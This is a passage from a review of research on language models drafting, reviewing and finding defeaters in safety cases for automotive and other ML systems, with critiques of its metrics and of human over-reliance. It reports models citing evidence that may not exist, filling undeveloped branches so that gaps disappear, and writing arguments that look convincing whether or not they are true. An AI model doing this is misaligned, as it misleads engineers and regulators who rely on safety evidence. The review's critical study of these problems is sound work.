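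The researchers then asked the model to recreate two published safety cases. One is for an X-ray scanner that must not give people too much radiation. The other is for a learned component in a car that uses tyre noise, picked up by microphones at the wheels, to detect whether the road is dry. Both safety cases are tiny. The tyre-noise argument, for example, has three goals and seven pieces of evidence. The four prompts covered every combination of including or omitting facts about the system and the rules of GSN. The researchers ran each prompt four times for each system, which produced 32 safety cases.

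Three people rated every result against the original, again from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The average was 3.0 for the tyre-noise component and 3.4 for the scanner, or "moderately correct". Including facts about the system improved the rating for the tyre-noise component from 3.5 to 2.8 without the GSN rules and from 3.25 to 2.5 with them.

GPT-4 also added things that the originals lacked, which Sivakumar and colleagues count as a strength. In one run for the scanner, it added a goal about complying with all relevant safety standards and supported it with certification documents, training records and operation manuals. This might be a useful reminder for a safety engineer. But the prompt for that run contained no facts about the scanner, so GPT-4 had no information about whether any of these documents existed. If an engineer left them in the safety case without checking, it could cite evidence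 that does not exist.

The wording of the prompts may encourage this. For the tyre-noise component, the researchers asked for a "structured and convincing argument that the classifier fulfilled its technical requirements". A model that follows this instruction will produce an argument that the classifier met its requirements, whether or not it did.

### Patterns as predicate rules

In the GPT-4 study, the model had to devise both the structure and the content of the argument. Odu and colleagues (2025) instead supply the structure by putting an argument pattern in the prompt. Patterns are usually diagrams, so the researchers first rewrite each one as a list of predicates, which are short statements about the diagram's elements and how they connect.

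Some predicates name the elements, such as `Goal(ID, Description)` and `Solution(ID, Description)`. Others describe the links between them, such as `SupportedBy(X, [C], D)`, which means that element X, at depth D in the diagram, has the elements C directly below it. A third group marks what an engineer still has to settle in a pattern. `HasPlaceholder(X)` marks an element with a blank to fill, `HasChoice` marks alternative lines of argument, and `HasMultiplicity` marks an element that may need several copies.

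The fullest prompt contains, besides the pattern:

- an explanation of the GSN elements, with instructions for turning a pattern into an argument
- the definitions of the predicates
- facts about the system, such as how it operates and what its tests found
- one worked example, consisting of a pattern for another system and the argument that people made from it.

The model returns the argument as an indented list of labelled elements, which a person or a tool can redraw as a GSN diagram.

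One of the test systems is ACAS Xu, which keeps drones from colliding. Its pattern concerns security threats, and four of the elements contain the placeholder "System". The predicates for two of them might look like this (the format follows Odu and colleagues, but the descriptions are invented):

```
Goal(G0, "{System} is acceptably secure against threats")
Context(C0, "Description of {System}")
HasPlaceholder(G0)
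HasPlaceholder(C0)
IncontextOf(G0, [C0], 0)
```

The model finds the name of the system in the prompt, puts it in place of the braces and drops the predicates:

```
G0: ACAS Xu is acceptably secure against threats
    C0: Description of ACAS Xu
```

A search-and-replace command could do this much, but multiplicity is harder. The pattern for BlueROV2, an underwater vehicle that follows pipelines, contains `HasMultiplicity(S1, G3, 1 of *)`, which means that GSN strategy S1 needs one or more copies of goal G3. A language model has to work out the number of copies from the text, whereas a weaving program would count the matching items in the design model.

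In the preprint of the same paper, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) report different results from two models for BlueROV2. The human-written argument has three copies of G3 and 24 elements in all. GPT-4 Turbo produced only one copy of G3 and 18 elements. GPT-4o produced all three copies but also filled in two branches that the human authors had marked as undeveloped, which brought the total to 42 elements. The added text is not necessarily an improvement, because if no evidence supports it, it hides a gap that the human-written argument left visible.

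### Results for four systems

The researchers tested eight prompts, each with the pattern and the predicate definitions but with different combinations of the other material. They ran every combination of prompt, model and system five times, using two models and four systems, which produced 320 arguments. None of the four systems is a car. The only one with a learned component is a DeepMind program that diagnoses eye disease, which was used as the worked example.

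Three automatic scores measured how closely each argument resembled the one people had written. The software that computes "exact match" gives partial credit for text that is nearly the same. BLEU, which comes from research on machine translation, measures how many short sequences of words the two texts share. "Semantic similarity" converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. For all three, 1 means a perfect match.

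Two of the researchers also rated 40 of the arguments by hand, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). The prompt that produced these arguments included everything except the explanation of GSN, and it had the best automatic scores. The table gives GPT-4o's median scores with that prompt and the two raters' average rating.

| System | Exact match | BLEU | Semantic similarity | Raters (1 is best) |
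|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (drone collision avoidance) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| BlueROV2 (underwater vehicle) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| Infusion pump | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| Instant-messaging server | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 2.7 |

The raters gave GPT-4o an average of 2.75 and GPT-4 Turbo 3.05, close to "moderately reasonable". Their judgments did not always match the automatic scores. They found the messaging server's arguments about as reasonable as BlueROV2's, although the exact-match scores were 0.10 and 0.80 respectively. The raters were partly looking for sensible elements that the human version lacked, which the automatic scores did not measure.

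When the models received only a short, plain request and no pattern, their exact match and BLEU scores never exceeded 0.05, and their semantic similarity scores never exceeded 0.23. Many of the resulting arguments had no clear hierarchy. In one, GPT-4o used seven different abbreviations for solutions, and in another, GPT-4 Turbo added an element called "Inference", which GSN does not have.

The additional material greatly improved the scores, but much of the gain may come from the pattern alone. For ACAS Xu, GPT-4o reached an exact match of 0.82 and a similarity of 0.85 when the prompt had only the pattern and the predicate definitions, with no example and no facts about the drone system beyond its name. That exact-match score is higher than the 0.77 in the table, probably because the human version repeats most of the pattern's wording, and its upper part differs from the pattern only in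 having "ACAS Xu" where the pattern has "System". The score of the pattern itself with its blanks unfilled would be a useful baseline, but the paper does not give it.

Including facts about the system made more difference for the infusion pump, whose pattern has 21 placeholders. When the prompt contained the example and the explanation of GSN, GPT-4o's similarity score was 0.81 with facts about the pump and 0.37 without them. This is better evidence that a model can pick the right details out of a description.

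The models may also have seen the answers during training. Odu and colleagues acknowledge that the published arguments are older than the models' training data. Rewriting the patterns as predicates makes the questions look new, but it doesn't prevent a model from reproducing an answer it has memorised.

### The Baidu Apollo trial

In 2025, Odu, Belle and Wang applied the method to a self-driving system in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*. They wrote a safety case by hand for Apollo's trajectory predictor and then had GPT-4o recreate it. Apollo is an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, with more than 28 learned models. The predictor estimates where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go next and how likely each path is. The planning software uses these predictions to choose a path for the car.

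They began with a HARA. They listed five functions of the predictor, such as predicting an obstacle's position and assigning it a priority, and put the word "wrongly" in front of each to get five malfunctions. A prediction that is correct but too late does not appear on the list. They combined the malfunctions with seven driving situations and arrived at four safety goals:

- The car shall not have rear-end collisions because it misjudged how an obstacle would stop or accelerate.
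- It shall not collide with obstacles at an intersection.
- It shall not collide with an obstacle because it gave the obstacle the wrong priority.
- It shall not collide with an obstacle that it classified wrongly.

From these, the researchers derived more detailed requirements and filled in argument patterns from AMLAS. They used only three of its six stages: scoping, safety requirements and deployment. They omitted data management, model learning and model verification because they followed an adaptation of AMLAS for systems already in use. The argument therefore doesn't cover how Baidu trained the predictor or how well it performs on test data.

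The argument also assumes that the incoming sensor and location data are accurate and current, that every obstacle is either a vehicle or a pedestrian, and that all obstacles act independently. The last assumption is hard to accept for a trajectory predictor because drivers and pedestrians constantly react to one another.

Two of the researchers reviewed the draft on nine criteria, mostly about how clear and well-formed the argument is. They gave it average scores of 1.33 and 1.22, where 1 is best. After revisions, the safety case had 38 GSN elements, including 15 goals, six strategies and five solutions.

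The researchers then had GPT-4o generate the same safety case under two conditions, with five runs each. In the first, the prompt contained the pattern, the predicate definitions, the explanation of GSN, the eye-disease example and facts about Apollo. In the second, they asked in a few plain sentences for a tree-structured safety case for the trajectory predictor.

| Mean score over five runs | Full engineering knowledge | Plain request |
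|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| BLEU | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.82 | 0.212 |

Odu and colleagues conclude that combining human expertise with a language model is a promising way to create safety cases, and that the model speeds up the work.

### The manual work inside the prompt

The comparison is uneven because the facts about Apollo in the better prompt included artefacts from the researchers' own manual analysis, which had also led to the reference safety case. People had already found the hazards and derived the requirements, so GPT-4o only had to arrange existing material in a given structure, the most clerical of the three jobs described at the start. That has some value, but it replaces only a small part of the months of work that proponents want to save.

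The plain request included neither the facts about Apollo nor the pattern, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The results for ACAS Xu suggest that a pattern can raise the scores considerably without any facts. A third condition, with the pattern but no facts about Apollo, would have helped.

Odu and colleagues report no timings. A fair measurement of speed would include the hours people spent on the HARA, on preparing the prompt and on correcting the output.

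The researchers also ask whether a language model can outperform human experts at this task. The scores can't show this because they measure similarity to the human version, so an exact copy would score highest. If GPT-4o had added a goal for late predictions, which were missing from the hazards, its score would probably have dropped. Human reviewers could have given it credit for the addition, but the researchers left a manual assessment of the generated safety cases to future work.

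The human version may not deserve this role. The researchers wrote it from public sources and acknowledge that none of Apollo's developers had reviewed it. They had few published safety cases to use instead. In the thesis *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) surveyed the research literature and found important areas with no full safety case. The trial shows that GPT-4o could produce something similar to what the researchers wrote, but not whether either version is a good argument about Apollo.

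### The one-millimetre requirement

One number in the reference safety case illustrates the problem. The researchers require the predictor to keep its average displacement error to 0.001 metres. This error is the distance between the predicted and the actual position, averaged over the moments of the prediction:

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

Here p̂ₜ is the predicted position at moment t, pₜ is the actual position, and T is the number of moments.

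Predictors cannot meet a one-millimetre limit for moving people and cars. Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second, and the predictor gets the direction exactly right but the speed wrong by 1%. The prediction error grows by 1.4 centimetres per second and reaches 4.2 centimetres after three seconds. The average error over those three seconds is about 2.1 centimetres, or 21 times the limit. No predictor can estimate a stranger's walking speed that precisely, let alone predict whether the person is about to stop.

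The paper doesn't explain where the figure comes from. It may be a mistake, perhaps a confusion of units, but it got through the whole process, even though the argument cites reviews by domain experts as evidence that the requirements are valid. Because the verification stage is missing, nobody had to compare the limit with a measured error, which would have exposed the problem immediately.

GPT-4o could repeat the one-millimetre figure and get full marks. A current model might well notice that the figure is absurd, particularly if the engineer asks it to look for mistakes, but pointing that out would have lowered its score in this trial.

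The AMLAS deployment stage calls for a log of erroneous behaviour, in which a team records what went wrong when the component ran in the system. Odu and colleagues assumed that nobody had detected any erroneous behaviour and left the log out of the argument, another choice that a generator would copy without flagging it. The omission is understandable in an exercise in method, but in a real safety case it would remove the main place where evidence against the component could turn up. A reader of the finished diagram could not tell whether the component had run without errors or whether nobody had looked. SMIRK's published counts of missed pedestrians are much more useful on this point.

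### Text similarity and the lost "not"

The scores would be a poor measure even with a perfect reference. Semantic similarity in these studies is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, one for each text. In the simplest version, the numbers record which words occur. Take these two sentences:

- The predictor does not miss pedestrians at junctions.
- The predictor does miss pedestrians at junctions.

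The first sentence has eight different words and the second has seven, all of which appear in the first. Their cosine similarity is 7/√(8 × 7), or about 0.94, even though one sentence supports a safety claim and the other contradicts it. Removing the only "not" from an argument with 500 different words would leave a similarity of 0.999. A wrong number also barely lowers the score, even if a model changes SMIRK's limit on missed pedestrians from 7% to 70%.

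More sophisticated versions use a neural network to turn the text into numbers that reflect its meaning, but they can be just as insensitive. Sivakumar and colleagues used one called BERT for the 32 safety cases. For the tyre-noise component, similarity was 0.90 when GPT-4 had neither facts nor GSN rules, and 0.88 when facts were added. The human raters saw a clear improvement between the same two conditions, from 3.5 to 2.8 on the scale where lower is better. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that the similarity score reflects shared meaning but not structure.

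The 0.90 also shows why similarity scores should not be compared across studies. GPT-4 scored 0.90 with no facts about the system, while GPT-4o scored 0.212 for Apollo with similarly little information. Much of this gap may come from the different ways of computing similarity.

Changing the example can sharply lower exact match while barely affecting semantic similarity, so an engineer who checks only semantic similarity could miss the drop. When Odu and colleagues replaced the eye-disease example with the one for ACAS Xu, GPT-4o's exact match for BlueROV2 fell from 0.65 to 0.20, while its semantic similarity went from 0.88 to 0.89.

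A safety argument also depends on which evidence supports which claim, and a score for the whole text can miss a test report placed under the wrong goal. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) matched the elements of generated arguments from the GPT-4 study and the pattern study with those of the human versions, then checked whether the same elements were connected. On a combined measure of missing and superfluous links, where 1 is perfect, the arguments from the GPT-4 study scored 0.18 and those from the pattern study scored 0.50. The share of human elements that had a match was much higher, at 99% and 75%. Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that language models reproduce content more reliably than structure.

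Both halves of that conclusion are weakly supported. Because the data contained only the text of the generated elements, GPT-4o had to infer the links, and some of the bad links may be its mistakes rather than the original model's. The content figures may mostly reflect whether the generated argument has enough elements to match with the human ones, because the paper's definition of a match requires no minimum similarity. The average argument lengths are consistent with this. In the pattern study, human arguments average 24.2 elements and generated ones 17.1, so about 71% of the human elements could be matched even if the texts had nothing in common. In the GPT-4 study, the generated arguments are longer than the human ones, so nearly every human element is matched.

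A better test would plant known errors in an argument, such as a wrong limit, a missing "not" or a test report attached to the wrong claim, and count how many a scoring method detects. None of the three studies that generated arguments with GPT-4 and its successors did this.

### An agent with a company's files

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and their results are mainly of historical interest. Current models should make fewer of their basic errors, such as inconsistent labels or leftover pattern symbols. The change in how people use the models is more important. Odu and colleagues selected the facts and put them in the prompt, but an agent (a language model that can use tools over many steps) can search for the facts itself.

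In a trial published in August 2026, Ikhwantri and colleagues used a language-model agent to draft arguments for PATROLIoT, a wildfire monitor that detects smoke and fire using a camera and machine learning. The arguments concern cybersecurity under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, so the trial is only indirectly relevant to driving. The agent runs on Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. This matters to manufacturers, who may not want to send confidential design documents to an outside service.

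The agent receives one legal requirement and a short description of the product. It then works as follows:

1. It writes a search query and looks through the company's documents, which the software has cut into overlapping pieces of 3,000 characters.
2. It reads the results and refines the query, and repeats this until it judges that it has enough.
3. It writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence, and records where each piece of evidence came from.

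The agent's instructions require it to be explicit about gaps. It produced 70 assurance cases for seven requirements. They contain 356 pieces of evidence, and 307 of these (86%) refer to a source in the company's records. This is an advance on the X-ray scanner's imaginary training records because a reviewer can look up the source.

Ikhwantri and colleagues state that the 86% measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. The agent could cite a genuine test report that doesn't support the claim above it. The references can also be vague. Only 22 of the 42 different sources they lead to have a name with a file extension, so a reviewer may have to search for some of the others. A separate program checks whether each claim follows from what is beneath it. It was right 88% of the time, but on a test set of at most 30 pairs of statements.

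The remaining 49 pieces of evidence have no source. Ikhwantri and colleagues treat them as a useful sign of gaps in the company's documentation. Some may reflect real gaps, but the agent could also have missed an existing document or made up plausible evidence. The company would have to write the missing document in the first case, improve the search in the second, and delete the claim in the third. Only someone who knows the files can tell which case applies.

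## Whether automated drafting helps: objections and replies

People who propose drafting safety arguments with a language model usually add that an engineer will check the draft. Graydon and Lehman (2025), who work on safety-critical avionics at NASA, argue in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* that this check is the weak point of the plan. After the US aviation regulator suggested that AI could generate certification documents automatically, they looked for evidence that this works.

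### The NASA objection

Graydon and Lehman argue that a safety argument is valuable because writing it makes engineers examine their evidence. An engineer who has to connect a test report to a claim must decide whether the report supports it, and sometimes discovers that it doesn't. They write that "you can't automate away the thinking", which they consider the hard part of the job.

Robin Bloomfield, who also worked on the templates for autonomous systems described earlier, takes a similar view of safety cases in *Understanding* (2026). He writes that the UK nuclear regulator treats a safety case as a way for people to show that they understand the risks they are accepting. He warns that people often think they understand a system in detail until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A fluent draft could make this worse, because a reviewer who finds it easy to read may wrongly conclude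 that they understand the system.

The next premise is that language models write without regard for truth. Graydon and Lehman take the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who called such speech "bullshit" and distinguished it from lying. Lehman's *LLMs Are BS* describes how the models blend true and false statements seamlessly. In one example, a Google search for safety cases for "PES", which engineers use to mean programmable electronic systems, returned an AI summary about personal protective equipment. The summary combined a passable outline of a safety case with advice about masks and gloves. Graydon and Lehman expect models to repeat the mistakes in their training data and to struggle with unusual cases.

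Someone therefore has to catch the errors, and supervising a draft is a different task from writing one. Graydon and Lehman say nobody knows how well people supervise such drafts. They also suspect that having a draft makes the necessary thinking harder to do well and more tempting to cut short. Their 14 open questions include whether engineers would still notice counterevidence, ask for more evidence when they need it, and argue each claim to the right depth.

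One objection is that automated drafting might reduce safety or fail to cut costs. The tool saves engineers only some typing unless they also think less about the argument, and thinking less reduces safety.

This reasoning leaves out work that is neither typing nor thinking about safety. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025) distinguishes struggle that produces understanding from struggle that only gets in the way. An engineer who spends an afternoon looking for the right version of a test report learns little about the vehicle, so a search tool could save that time harmlessly. But it is hard to tell in advance which struggle is useful, because someone looking for one report may come across another that contradicts the argument.

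### Fourteen works and eight studies

Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, including two theses and a position paper. Seven proposed generating arguments or parts of them, six proposed generating defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim), and four proposed translating arguments into a formal language for analysis. Some proposed more than one use. Only eight studied whether the method works, using three kinds of study.

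Four works contained a knowledge quiz. One group asked a model 13 questions about a notation and gave it six small drawing tasks, such as connecting a goal to two subgoals. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals anyone can find online. They also think that testing a model this way confuses the diagram with the argument it represents.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2023) gives little evidence that the model can find flaws in other people's safety arguments. The team asked it 22 questions about Eliminative Argumentation, a notation that shows defeaters as separate elements in the diagram. Two researchers rated the answers 1.40 on average, on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The model did best on questions about how the notation's elements connect (1.13)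 and worst on questions about what they mean (1.78). But one typical task was to make up a claim and a defeater for it, which is much easier than finding the flaw in someone else's claim. The team left the search for defeaters in real assurance cases to a later phase.

Six works tested whether a model could replicate something people had written. Graydon and Lehman worry that the models had memorised the human versions. They also question whether small examples from academic papers are worth copying, since much of what a real certification involves is missing from such papers. Most of these doubts apply to the Baidu Apollo trial, which is also a replication study.

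The remaining studies compare models or prompts with each other. Researchers usually score the output against the same sort of human-made example, so these comparisons can identify the best tool without showing that it is good enough. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence that these tools can produce full safety arguments in any domain.

That conclusion is fair, but it means only that the benefit is unproven. None of the studies measured whether drafts make engineers worse at their work, so the survey doesn't show harm either.

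Bloomfield tested the translation idea himself by having Google's Gemini Pro turn 285 real safety claims into simple logical statements. The translation lost or changed the meaning of 36 claims (13%), a modest but worrying error rate. In one, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became just "complexities". Translating the statements back into English exposed many of these losses, but it can miss an error in the first translation because the model may faithfully translate the wrong statement back.

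### Patterns and checklists for people

A new method should be at least as good as the alternatives, including engineers working with other aids. Graydon and Lehman suggest that if language models are useful because they have absorbed common patterns of argument or common defeaters, engineers could instead use written patterns or a checklist of defeaters.

SMIRK's team already worked this way with the AMLAS patterns. A checklist for pedestrian detectors could include the question "Does any group have a much higher miss rate than the average?", which would have directed attention to the people at the edge of the frame. It would require almost no resources and wouldn't introduce invented facts. Its weakness is that its questions are general, whereas a model can generate objections to a particular claim. Graydon and Lehman report no trial of their alternative, so it is as unproven as the drafts.

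### How people behave when a machine goes first

Research on other kinds of automation supports the worry about supervision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two common errors: people follow incorrect advice, and they miss problems that the tool did not flag. An engineer reviewing a drafted safety argument might accept a test report that doesn't support its claim, or might not notice that the draft has no goal for pedestrians at night.

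Explanations can make people rely on a tool more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. An engineer can easily check a number in a draft by opening the report it cites. Checking that the draft is complete is much harder, because the engineer has to think through the hazards again to find what is missing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that people over-rely on AI when making decisions, including medical diagnoses, but adds that how much they do so seems to depend on the task, the interface and their accountability. Engineers who sign a safety case are accountable for it, so they may be more careful than the people in some of these studies.

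Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, tries to calculate the effect for hazard analysis. In his example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the safety issues and the AI finds 65%. An engineer who sees the AI's list first is less able to find what it missed, and Siddique gives four reasons:

- The list narrows the engineer's idea of what counts as a hazard (a factor of 0.8).
- Checking the list leaves only 30% of the effort for independent search (0.3).
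- Engineers doubt their own findings when the AI didn't make them, and keep only 70% (0.7).
- Managers shorten the schedule because the first draft took minutes (0.6).

Multiplied together, the factors come to about 0.10. With one engineer, the share of issues found is

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) · 0.10 · q_h

where q_AI is the AI's share and q_h is the engineer's share when working alone. The result is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or 68%, well below the 85% that the engineer would find without the AI. If the engineer instead finishes an analysis first and then asks the AI for gaps, the result is 90%.

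Siddique says that these factors are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The model therefore shows only how a draft could do harm. He also makes an arithmetic error that favours drafts. He writes that the AI would have to find at least 74% of the issues for the draft to do no harm, but his formula gives 84%.

The calculation is still useful because it separates the order of work from the quality of the AI. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Siddique also cites Dell'Acqua and colleagues' field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

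A regulator can't tell from the finished document whether a team thought independently or only edited a draft, because, as Siddique points out, the resulting hazard tables may look identical. Ikhwantri and Marijan are developing software to tell generated arguments from human ones, but knowing that a draft was generated would not show how carefully anyone checked it.

### Models that attack the argument

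Language models can also look for flaws in arguments that people have written. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, explains why this is safer than asking a model to support a safety claim. Suppose an engineer asks whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night, and the model answers yes, citing infrared sensors that the car doesn't have. The answer gives the engineer false confidence in the braking. If the model instead invents a defeater (a reason to doubt the claim), the engineer wastes some time on a false doubt.

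*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested the idea early on, using GPT-3.5 on two assurance cases. The first covers the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and has 61 claims and 103 defeaters written by people. The second covers whether a small drone has enough battery charge for its mission, and has six claims and 20 defeaters. The model was given one claim at a time, with no information about the system, and was asked to list every defeater it could find. Two researchers then compared its answers with the human defeaters.

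In both cases the model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed fewer than 15%, or 17 in total. The researchers had only recently written the drone case, which makes it less likely that GPT-3.5 was repeating its training data. This weakens one of the NASA objections to replication studies.

The 17 misses show that GPT-3.5 had difficulty with defeaters that question an unstated assumption. For example, one claim about a collider relies on a 10 MHz signal to indicate that the beam may stay on. The human analysts asked whether another signal of similar frequency could be mistaken for it, while GPT-3.5's response assumed that the system was monitoring the right signal.

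When Gohar and Lutz asked for more defeaters in the drone case, the model produced five reasonable ones that the analysts had overlooked. In one, the drone uses up its battery dodging bird attacks, which do happen. All five are ways for the drone to need more charge than planned, so a good hazard analysis might have found them anyway. Graydon and Lehman ask more generally what the search for defeaters adds to the hazard analysis, and how much work it takes, if many defeaters are simply failure conditions. Gohar and Lutz mention some far-fetched defeaters about budget constraints but don't say how many irrelevant ones the model produced, so CoDefeater doesn't show how much work the search takes.

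Viger and his collaborators tested their tool in conditions closer to normal engineering work. Reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters for the collider and for an adaptive cruise control, and found that about 5% contained hallucinations that could not be corrected. Eight practitioners also used the tool while working on assurance cases and added about 32% of its defeaters. People found some defeaters that the model missed (about 23%), and the model found some that people missed (about 30%). This is good evidence that a model can supplement a human search, but there was no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether having help made the practitioners search less thoroughly.

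Bloomfield noticed this temptation in himself. He had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro look for defeaters for the claims in a project report. They found the general class of the defeater he considered key, but not the defeater itself. He said the process helped clarify his thoughts but was also "somewhat addictive", and warned that it can replace actual thinking.

He also tried to estimate how many defeaters remained undiscovered, with a method biologists use to count fish. If one model finds n₁ defeaters, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. The models found about 40 defeaters, which gave an estimated total of 70. Bloomfield doesn't consider the number meaningful, and it is probably too low because the formula assumes the two searches are independent, while models with similar training data tend to find, and miss, the same things.

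### Automatic grades for defeaters

If practitioners reject two-thirds of the defeaters, a program that filters out the poor ones would save time. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, tried to build one from Viger's data. Two reviewers had graded three parts of each defeater: what is wrong, where in the argument, and why it matters. They gave each part 0 if it was missing, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific.

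The reviewers often disagreed. Their highest kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was 0.442. For the "why" part of the cruise-control defeaters, they gave the same grade to 42 of 75, about as many as expected by chance.

Rohlinger and colleagues report that their main classifier reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. But for this score, a grade seems to have counted as correct if it matched either reviewer's, which is easy when one reviewer gives a 1 and the other a 2. Against one reviewer at a time, the classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave nearly everything the top grade, including 40 of the 42 cruise-control defeaters in the test set for "why". A simpler classifier equalled the best score on that part, 0.88, and its published figures exactly match those of a program that always answers 2.

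Such a filter would remove almost nothing. More importantly, experts disagree about what makes a good defeater, which also makes the success rates in the other studies less certain.

### Models as reviewers

A model could also take over part of the supervision by reviewing the whole argument. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues tested this in *LLMs as Judges* (November 2025) with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed four human-written assurance cases, including the one for Baidu Apollo, against four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is clear and complete enough, and whether it is convincing. With three kinds of prompt and five runs each, this produced 960 reviews.

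One researcher rated all the reviews from 1 (best) to 5. DeepSeek-R1 did best when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example. Its reviews were very well explained, averaging 1.2 for informativeness, but only moderately helpful, averaging 2.7 for usefulness. This combination is risky if reviewers judge a text by its fluency.

The models also graded the assurance cases, but their agreement with one another was close to chance (kappa between −0.16 and 0.15). A manufacturer could therefore get a different verdict by choosing a different model.

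Yu and colleagues had no list of correct answers, but they knew of some faults in the infusion-pump case, which uses the same label for several elements and contains goals with no support. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicate labels, but sometimes missed unsupported goals, which matter much more for safety. Gemini 2.0 Flash also reported that a goal with evidence had none, apparently because another goal had the same label.

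These results don't answer the NASA objection. Yu and colleagues conclude that people must refine the reviews, so the engineer would have to supervise both the draft and the review. An independent review might still help, especially if it identifies specific faults that an engineer can quickly confirm.

### What better models would change

Current models would almost certainly find more flaws and invent fewer facts than the ones in these trials. This weakens the premise that models write without regard for truth. A low error rate doesn't strictly refute that premise, because Frankfurt's point was about how a text is produced, but engineers care mainly about the errors. Agents that cite their sources also make those errors easier to catch. The objection that models can only imitate small academic examples would no longer be convincing if a model wrote a sound, full-size argument for a system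 it had never seen.

Better models don't ensure that people supervise them well, and may make supervision worse. Suppose one model makes ten errors in a draft and a wary engineer catches eight, leaving two. A better model makes only four, but the engineer has learned to trust it and catches just one, leaving three.

The premise about thinking is partly a matter of values. If a model's arguments became more reliable than an engineer's, a passenger might prefer a correct argument that nobody fully understood to a flawed one that its author understood well. Bloomfield would object that people have to take responsibility for putting the car on the road, and can't do so for risks they don't understand. In practice, someone would also have to establish that the model's arguments are more reliable, and so far this has depended on experts who understand the systems.

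### An experiment with planted flaws

Graydon and Lehman call for experiments on human performance, and Siddique wants controlled studies of different ways of working. Bloomfield suggests giving reviewers plausible but flawed output and testing whether they can still defend an argument without the tool. A trial could combine these ideas.

Each engineer would receive the same documents about a learned pedestrian detector and have to produce a safety argument, or explain why the evidence doesn't support one. The organisers would plant perhaps ten flaws in the documents, such as:

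- a requirement that no detector could meet, like Apollo's one-millimetre limit
- a test report for an earlier version of the model
- an average that hides a high miss rate for one group of pedestrians
- a hazard for which nobody wrote a requirement.

The flaws have to be in the documents, because engineers who work without a draft would never see flaws that exist only in the draft. The organisers would randomly assign the engineers to four groups. The first would write from the documents alone, the second would also have patterns and a checklist, the third would edit a model's draft, and the fourth would write its own argument and then use a model to look for weaknesses in it.

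Graders who don't know which group an engineer was in would count the flaws the engineer found, the false alarms and any new errors in the final argument. The organisers would record the hours each engineer spent, then question each one without letting them use the tool.

The trial would need far more people than Viger's eight practitioners. Suppose engineers find 60% of the flaws on average, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points between individuals. The organisers would then need about 75 engineers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, or about 20 per group for a 20-point difference. Few manufacturers could spare 300 safety engineers to fill four groups of 75, so the organisers might have to drop a group or accept that they could detect only large effects.

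If the engineers who edited drafts found as many flaws in less time, the NASA objection would be much weaker for arguments of this kind. If they found fewer, but those who wrote first and then used the model found more, manufacturers should keep the model and have engineers write first. If the checklist did as well as the model, manufacturers could use the checklist instead and would not have to supervise a model.

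One session would not show how engineers behave after a year with the tool. Siddique expects the tool's influence to be strong at first and then weaken as engineers learn its limits, though it may grow again as they become complacent. The organisers would have to retest the same people after months of ordinary use, with new flaws that nobody had warned them about.

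## Automated and manual hazard analysis compared

Language models can also do much of the hazard analysis that a safety argument rests on. Whether to use them for this depends on how they compare with a team of engineers on five criteria: hazards found, correct risk ratings, consistency, effort, and the discovery of new kinds of hazard. So far, the models' only clear advantage is that they reduce the effort of writing a first draft.

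### SAFARI: 3,000 cases of one malfunction

The best evidence on risk ratings comes from *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026), a benchmark built from 3,000 HARA cases. Certified safety engineers wrote the original cases in workshops for real vehicle projects. Every case concerns the same malfunction, in which the car produces unrequested drive force. The cases differ in the manoeuvre, road, weather, other road users, speeds and distances. The models are given the malfunction in the question, so SAFARI doesn't test whether they would have found it.

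For each case, a model describes the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. It then rates exposure, severity and controllability, which the table in ISO 26262 maps to an integrity level. The model also writes a safety goal and estimates how long the fault can last before it causes harm.

Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. They used two prompts, both containing three solved cases from the rest of the collection. One prompt also told the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

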